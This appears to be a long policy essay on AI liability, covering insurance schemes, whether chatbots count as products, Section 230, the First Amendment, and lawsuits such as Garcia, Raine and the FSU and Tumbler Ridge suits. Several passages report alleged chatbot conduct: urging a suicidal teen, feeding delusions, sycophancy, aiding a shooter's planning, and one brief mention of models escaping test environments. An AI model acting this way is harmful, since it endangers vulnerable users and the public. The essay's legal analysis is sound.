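Capping and sharing liability gives each developer less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $31.5 million (0.5% of $6.3 billion). A developer that cared only about money would not take the precaution.

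But its competitors would save a combined $126 million, and its insurer $10 million. In total, those who pay into the scheme would save $167.5 million, more than the precaution costs. The scheme could therefore encourage caution if someone acting for all of them could insist on the precaution.

Insurers can press a careless company to take more care by charging it more, inspecting it, or refusing to cover it until it fixes a problem. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. An AI insurer might refuse to cover a developer until it had secured its test environments so that models could not escape. Insurers can also pay for research that no single company would fund, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests.

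But an insured company may take more risks because it doesn't bear its own losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) draws on studies of many kinds of insurance to examine when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. He finds that they are most likely to do so for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers do less to punish a company for those. Environmental insurance, for example, seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes to have increased small, frequent leaks.

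When liability depends on carelessness, an insurer may find it cheaper to hide carelessness than to fix it. Trout cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that lawyers hired by cyber insurers concealed damaging information about policyholders' security. An insurer with a monopoly might even want to keep industry standards low, because juries compare a defendant with its competitors. Strict liability removes much of the incentive to do either.

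Trout also favours a single specialised insurer with a few large clients, because thorough inspections are then worth their cost and no rival can copy the insurer's safety research and undercut its prices. His first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual of the five developers would want the $100 million precaution, because its owners would collectively save the full $167.5 million.

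The mutual that insures nuclear reactor operators' property requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. When one utility ignored the Institute's warnings, the Institute took its concerns to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. AI developers might find such cooperation harder, because they compete for customers far more than utilities with local monopolies do, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets.

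These conditions won't arise by themselves, so Trout wants a law that requires insurance. He warns that a broad requirement with limits of only around $100 million would let insurers exclude catastrophes and let Google or Microsoft insure itself through a subsidiary. He would require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that none of them owns alone.

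Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, about 30 to 45 times the rate for a nuclear site. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form the mutual, or force insurers to cover them jointly. At 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic, which had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, could afford that.

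Trout's case for insurers as regulators is plausible but mostly qualitative. He doesn't estimate how many accidents insurers would prevent. His employer stands to gain if governments require AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Ordinary business policies may cover many small AI accidents, often without mentioning AI. A general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a physical product injured someone. A technology company's errors-and-omissions policy might pay if its AI agent put a bug in a client's software. When the wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to favour the policyholder. But nearly all policies exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't pay if a model disabled a power grid.

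Insurers are now removing some cover for ordinary accidents. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025, and that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims.

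Some insurers instead sell specialist policies that cover, for example, losses from a chatbot's invented answers. But Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific cover. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so it benefits from demand for such policies. The exclusions matter most to victims when a small deployer causes the harm, because without insurance it may be unable to pay large damages.

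Frontier developers have very little insurance compared with the losses they might cause. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, and Anthropic was using its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

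In a prospectus filed in October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but the warning matches what insurers told Trout. It suggests that a legal duty to buy insurance would achieve little unless the government also helped to create a supply of coverage.

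### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Opponents of nuclear power have long called the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy. The Clamshell Alliance's *Inadequate Accident Insurance* argues that the industry still couldn't afford the risk of a catastrophe on its own. The same criticism applies to a cap on AI liability. Under the hypothetical scheme, a $50 billion disaster would exceed the cap by $16.5 billion. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1%, victims or taxpayers would bear an expected loss of $165 million a year.

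Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a high cap with compulsory insurance gives victims more than they would otherwise get. This argument is good for a start-up with few assets, but much weaker for Google, or for Anthropic today, unless the cap is far higher than insurers could support.

Japan's experience supports both sides. Japanese law does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, so after the 2011 Fukushima disaster Tokyo Electric paid victims more than ¥10 trillion, several times what the American layers could provide. But the company could pay only because the state financed it, which left the public bearing the initial cost.

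Trout's scheme would face an additional obstacle in the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive bans such liability caps and lets victims sue other companies as well as the developer. The directive exempts nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, but not AI accidents. The EU would have to amend the directive before any member state could apply the scheme to claims under it.

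### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have struggled to do this for their own clients. If every developer paid the same premium, none would save money by becoming safer.

Trout responds that even a crude price, based on how widely a company's models are used, would discourage reckless expansion. Insurers can also require safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. He cites nuclear power as evidence that they can judge the risk of rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review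 of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

The nuclear example is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well insurers judge risk. Premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, which makes the implied risk look higher. Engineers also understood how a reactor core could melt. Trout concedes that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, and before September 2001 they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. An AI insurer might price a known danger, such as help with a cyberattack, reasonably well and still be bankrupted by one it didn't anticipate.

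### Many losses at once

An insurer can pay for one burnt house because thousands of other policyholders have paid premiums and had no fire. This doesn't work if all the houses burn on the same night. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, each with $5 million of insurance, and a faulty update makes the model delete their customers' property records. If every policy paid in full, insurers would owe $50 billion at once.

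Trout's scheme would reduce this problem by making only the developer liable, which would cap the insurers' exposure at the limit of the developer's policy. Some of the problem would remain, because developers use similar methods and a technique that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes defeats another's. In the hypothetical scheme, two $50 billion accidents in one year could cost each developer $12.6 billion. Nuclear owners face a similar risk, but two reactors are less likely to fail together than two models under attack from the same criminals.

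The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, a loss they hadn't expected. They quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and the federal government agreed to share future losses. Trout would have the government insure the part of AI risk that private insurers can't bear, and charge developers according to their risk. Developers would then pay for some of what is now a hidden subsidy, but officials would have to calculate the premium with no better data than insurers have.

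### Compensation across borders

A national scheme may do little for foreign victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot misinforms a patient, she can probably sue the local company, but it's unclear whether she could recover anything from the American developer.

Tran looks to nuclear conventions and vaccine injury funds for ways to share such losses between countries. Under the European nuclear conventions, the operator covers the first €700 million, the country where the reactor stands contributes up to €500 million, and the participating countries together provide another €300 million. An AI treaty could use the same order, with the developer paying first, its home country next and all the members last. But the European total of €1.5 billion would cover only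 a small fraction of a $50 billion loss. A separate worldwide convention would currently add only about $57 million for a nuclear accident in the United States.

The politics would be harder than for reactors. A reactor's neighbours know they are at risk and can press for a treaty before the reactor is built, whereas a frontier model can harm people in almost any country. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, would have to contribute the most while competing to stay ahead of each other. Tran regards this rivalry as a serious obstacle and doesn't propose a particular institution. Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good.

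Governments could instead set up a compensation fund financed by a levy on developers, perhaps in proportion to their computing power. Victims could then receive money without identifying the model that harmed them, which insurance for a single developer doesn't allow. But a flat levy wouldn't reward safety. The US oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, regardless of how careful the company is. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

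## Whether US courts treat a chatbot as a product

Caps, insurance pools and compensation funds for AI are still proposals, so people harmed by chatbots have to rely on existing law. In the United States, their lawsuits usually begin with an argument over whether a chatbot is a product. The EU's new directive lists software as a product, but American judges have to reason from older cases about books, games and phone apps.

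Whether a chatbot is a product affects who has to prove what. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a California claimant shows that a product's design injured her, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a chatbot isn't a product, she has to prove that the company was careless.

### Books, games and apps

Product liability developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property", plus things such as electricity that companies distribute in a similar way. A business that provides a service is normally liable only for carelessness. Companies sell software much as they sell goods, but it isn't tangible, and many run it for customers on their own servers, which looks more like a service.

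Courts have also declined to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents, because the threat of strict liability could discourage people from publishing ideas. But the court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, since pilots use it as a tool, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too.

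Medical advice from a chatbot falls somewhere between the mushroom book and the chart. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's dangerous advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI could compare the advice to the book, and the pastor could reply that ChatGPT, unlike a book, assessed his particular symptoms.

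Lawyers for injured users sue over design to try to avoid the rule that words are not products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed. In 2023, a federal judge in California reasoned similarly about some features of social media platforms. However, a state judge there had found earlier that year that Facebook was more like a service.

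Juries have since accepted the design argument. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words, because the chatbot writes the harmful words itself, while social media companies mostly display what other people have posted.

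### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, at a stage when the judge had to accept her allegations as true. She alleged that two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot model that Google refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left, founded Character Technologies and launched an app on which users talk to invented characters. The characters stutter, appear to type and often insist that they are real people.

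Sewell Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and spent most of his time on it with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character he loved what she would say if he came home to her right away. The chatbot's reply urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

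Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let almost all of Garcia's claims go ahead. Garcia objected to what the characters wrote, including sexual messages, and to how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate people. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

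She also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially helps to build the part into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Google wouldn't be liable merely because Character had used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the chatbot and supplied computing tailored to Character's needs. A frontier developer that helps a customer build a companion app on its model could face a similar claim.

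Garcia's case didn't depend entirely on product status. Conway also allowed an ordinary negligence claim, because Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the app's risks and could control them. The only claim Conway dismissed for good was for intentionally causing emotional distress.

A ruling at this stage decides only that the claims could succeed if the allegations are true. Nobody had tested Garcia's evidence, and a jury would still have had to decide whether the app's design caused Sewell's death. The defendants could also have repeated their arguments about products and speech before trial. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The suit settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling, and other judges are free to reject it.

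### Whether design can be separated from content

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the distinction makes no sense. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He points to *Angelilli v. Activision* (2025), in which an Illinois judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The judge thought "addictive" was just another word for engaging.

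Goldman also argues that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require such checks. This argument became weaker after he made it, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their users' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, 2025). The decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it would help Garcia with the sexual messages more than with the rest of her case.

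His broader objection holds for some features but not others. A court could hold a company liable for omitting an age check, a time limit or an alert to parents without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express. Flattery is harder, because a company can reduce it only by changing what the model says.

The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, would test the distinction further. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A book arguing for the same ideas wouldn't count as a product. The family's best answer is probably that a book can't spend three months adapting its argument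 to a child's replies.

### Whether Section 230 covers a model's own words

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels her neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create or develop.

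A chatbot's answer seems to be the company's own information under Section 230. The user supplies a question, and other people wrote most of the training data, but the model composes the sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Their opinions don't bind a court, but the text of the statute supports them.

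The Section 230 defence is stronger when a chatbot repeats a source. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result seemed to link a man to a crime against a child. A federal appeals court protected Google from liability because it had only shortened another site's text. A chatbot is in a similar position when it quotes a website word for word, but not when it invents an accusation while summarising the site.

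No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but neither *Garcia* nor *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) supports that claim. Conway never mentioned Section 230 in the *Garcia* order. In *Walters*, a radio host sued for libel after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. OpenAI won on ordinary libel grounds, including that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact.

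Claimants may be able to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service is designed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, because their sons believed the app would reward them for driving fast. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block the claim, since the claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted. A claim that ChatGPT should have alerted a parent might avoid Section 230 for the same reason.

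### Whether the First Amendment protects the output

A First Amendment defence threatens injured users more than the argument that a chatbot isn't a product, because it could defeat negligence claims as well as product claims. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

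She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being would then have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects.

Goldman finds Conway's doubt absurd because, he says, speech means stringing words together. He is probably right on this point. People use chatbots to get ideas and information, and a law that banned chatbots from criticising the president would raise a First Amendment problem even though no human had written the criticism.

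But courts sometimes award damages for harm caused by speech. Two California precedents are relevant because most of the suits against OpenAI are in that state. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. An appeals court rejected his parents' claim, distinguishing *Weirum* because the radio station had urged its listeners on in real time.

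A chatbot that encourages a particular user to kill himself resembles the radio station more than the song, because it replies in real time and the user's earlier messages may already show that he is suicidal. A chatbot that discusses whether life has meaning is closer to the song, so OpenAI would have a better First Amendment defence in the Habib suit than in one where ChatGPT had helped a user plan his death.

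Companies may also find it awkward to use both the First Amendment and Section 230 as defences. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them. A court could respond the same way if OpenAI called ChatGPT's answers its own speech. Character avoided this problem by relying on its users' First Amendment rights, so it never had to say who was speaking.

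OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting. In October 2026 the widow of one victim urged the court to reject it, according to Law360. A decision could influence the suits over suicides, although the shooting case also raises the separate problem of a user's crime.

### Raine and the California proceeding

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This design claim is promising because it identifies a safeguard that OpenAI could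 apparently have added at little cost.

OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide was unforeseeable, but a jury might still reduce the damages if it found the boy partly at fault.

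In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court order (*Order Re*, 2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Each family keeps its own claim, but one judge handles the common legal questions and the exchange of evidence. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which delayed *Raine*, the earliest of them.

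The families who requested coordination say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it. They object that it stores intimate details, imitates human mannerisms, tends to agree with users, is built to prolong conversations and is always available. They also say that OpenAI tested it too little and failed to warn people of the risks. They acknowledged in their petition that appeals courts had given little guidance on such claims.

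The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) analyses the eight cases described in the petition. Five concern deaths, two of them of minors. Four families also argue that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that the breach proves negligence. This argument is difficult because, although ChatGPT may have encouraged a user, the families have to show that the company, or someone whose state of mind counts as the company's, meant to do so.

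The proceeding has grown quickly. At a hearing in July 2026, the claimants' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the claimants (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Tech Justice Law expects the Habib suit and two others filed in October to join the proceeding.

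As of early December 2026, no judge in the California proceeding appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, and there is no sign of a trial date, verdict or appeal. A federal court could rule first. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide even though a similar case was already part of the California proceeding, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

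### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product in its complaint and blames it for users' suicides and, in part, for mass shootings. It also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each filed in their own state's courts, but they used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they weren't. They also accuse it of collecting children's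 data without proper consent, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

A deception claim avoids most of the problems the families face. It concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, so a state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI can't use Section 230 as a defense for its own marketing, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. A state still has to prove that the statements were misleading, and OpenAI can argue that calling a product "trustworthy" is too vague to be false.

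However, as with fines under the EU's AI Act, a state can win without any victim receiving compensation. The suits could still help families by revealing internal documents. They could also press OpenAI to settle, as Meta did in August 2026 over the states' similar claims about teenagers' use of social media. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the main claims in any of the nine states' suits.

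### Legislation and the American Law Institute

Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue the developers of AI systems under federal product liability law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the bill a claimant could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. If the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, the claimant might not need to identify the defect.

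The bill would especially help children. A developer wouldn't have to warn users about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. The bill would also help families like the Raines by making a developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer took all possible care. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant might recover from the deployer, which could be hard on a small business that had only used the model.

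The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give more protection. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and, like the preemption bills, will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January. Congress could amend Section 230 at the same time, but it can't remove a First Amendment defence by calling a chatbot a product.

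In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft has little chance of passing before January because it came so late in the session, but its sponsor could introduce it in the next Congress.

The American Law Institute's project on AI liability, led by New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld, could influence judges without a vote in Congress. The Institute decided to write principles, which can recommend new rules, because there was too little case law on AI for a Restatement. The wording of the principles could matter a great deal, since Conway cited the Institute's 1998 definition of a product in 2025. If the principles treat AI systems as products, claimants in every state will be able to quote them.

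## Who answers for harm done by a user or an autonomous agent

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the claimant still has to show that it caused her injury. That is hard when another person inflicted the injury, or when an AI agent did something nobody had told it to do. Suits over two mass shootings raise the first problem, and the break-ins of July 2026 raise the second.

### When someone else's crime breaks the causal chain

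Courts traditionally held that a deliberate crime ended the responsibility of anyone who had been careless beforehand. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed in Louisville and spilled petrol, which exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

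Modern courts excuse defendants less readily. Under the Second Restatement, a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk can't escape liability by pointing to the burglar who used them. Similarly, a developer whose own tests show that a model can help novices make biological weapons, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. But those tests would be of little use to someone whom a user had stalked or shot, because they revealed a different danger.

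Foreseeable harm doesn't always create a duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people whom criminals had shot with illegally obtained guns. The judges thought the makers were too remote from the shootings and feared exposing them to almost unlimited liability. A developer that runs its own chatbot is much closer to a criminal user than a gun maker is to a shooter, because the chatbot answers each of the user's questions and the developer can close the account.

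### When a company must warn or intervene

People generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt this rule in 1991.

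A chatbot company has far more people to watch than a therapist does. If a service with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them to the police each month, it would make 5,000 false reports a month. That is a good reason not to require companies to report every disturbing conversation, but a weaker reason to let them ignore a user whom their own staff have identified as dangerous.

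The claimant doesn't need to show a special relationship if the company helped create the danger. One suit against OpenAI concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. According to Courthouse News, the claimants say that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. If they can prove that ChatGPT gave him his motive in this way, OpenAI can't easily argue that it was only a bystander.

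### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025, a student shot and killed Tiru Chabba, who was visiting Florida State University for work. The *Complaint* (2026) that his widow, Vandana Joshi, filed in a Florida federal court in May describes months of conversations between the gunman and ChatGPT about his loneliness, suicide, Nazism and earlier school shootings. He allegedly uploaded photographs of guns and asked how many victims would attract national coverage and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that the union was busiest around lunchtime on weekdays, and he began shooting just before noon on a Thursday.

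Joshi accuses OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence, defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. She also sues the gunman for battery and all the defendants for wrongful death.

Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. Florida's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), after a shop sold a rifle to a very drunk man who then shot and paralysed his former girlfriend. The shop assistant dealt with the buyer in person, whereas Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never flagged the gunman's conversations for human review, so she has to rely mainly on what OpenAI should have known.

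She also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public when it promised to develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity". This argument looks weak because courts usually look for an undertaking to provide some particular protection, and a mission statement is much vaguer than that.

OpenAI has moved to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known the plan and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. The company has also said that ChatGPT only gave publicly available information, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*. That is partly a causation argument, because a student could easily have learned elsewhere that the union is busy at lunch. Some of ChatGPT's advice clearly didn't cause Chabba's death. It allegedly explained how to use a shotgun, but the shotgun didn't fire and the gunman used a pistol.

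The public-information defence would be weaker against the claim of a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026, because her case involves text that wasn't already public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients.

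Joshi's stronger argument is that the conversations taken together revealed a danger that no single question did. She says OpenAI could have built a system that flagged the pattern to a human reviewer. But she would have to prove that the reviewer would have called the police, and that the police would have stopped the gunman in time. Some of the most alarming questions came on the day of the attack. The earlier ones were about past shootings, which students and journalists also ask about.

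The complaint tries to show that OpenAI's own testers predicted the danger by citing some who thought an update to GPT-4o felt "slightly off", and OpenAI's later admission that it was wrong to release it. However, OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. The complaint also notes that METR, an outside testing group, had too little time to examine two other models, but it doesn't allege that the gunman used either. Joshi's allegation that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 about GPT-4o's sycophantic and manipulative style is more useful, since it at least concerns behaviour she blames for the attack. A test showing that ChatGPT kept helping users who seemed to be planning violence would be more useful still.

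As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion, or on the First Amendment defence that the widow opposed in the filing Law360 described. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

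If either woman wins, OpenAI might have to pay the whole award. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park, and Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the negligent defendants reduce their share of the damages by blaming the gunman. State legislators made an exception for property owners and managers in 2023, but a chatbot company would have trouble using it.

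### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Teachers, students and the principal sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 2 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They allege that OpenAI knew the suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in all. The province has also sued over the same failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

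If OpenAI really knew, it can't argue that the attack was unforeseeable, and the main dispute will be about duty. *Tarasoff* gives the survivors a Californian precedent, though a judge would have to extend it from therapists to a technology company. The judge might decide that British Columbia's law applies, because the shooting happened there. That could greatly reduce the survivors' damages, since Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering at roughly C$500,000.

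Under Californian law, however, a defendant who is partly to blame may owe only its share of the damages for pain and suffering. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the blame for an attack outside a bar to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, so the bar had to pay only 20% of those damages. On the same percentages, a survivor with $10 million of such damages would get $2 million from OpenAI and would have to seek anything more from the attacker.

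### Models with open weights

All of these claims assume that the developer could have done something about the user. A developer that has published a model's weights can't read the conversations, close an account or call the police. Victims therefore have to challenge the decision to publish.

Suppose a developer's tests show that anyone with its model's weights can remove the safeguards for $500 and then get help poisoning a reservoir. The developer publishes the weights anyway, and a year later somebody does that. The tests make the crime foreseeable, and the developer had reason to take more care before publishing the model because it couldn't recall it afterward. But the developer could reply that the attacker would have got the same help from another open model. If that is true, the victims can't show that withholding this model would have prevented the attack.

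They may also struggle to identify the model the attacker used. If he ran it on his own computer, he could have deleted the records. If he rented access from a hosting company, the company may have records of his conversations and could have cut off his access. The company might then be easier to sue than the developer, although it probably has less money.

### The July 2026 break-ins

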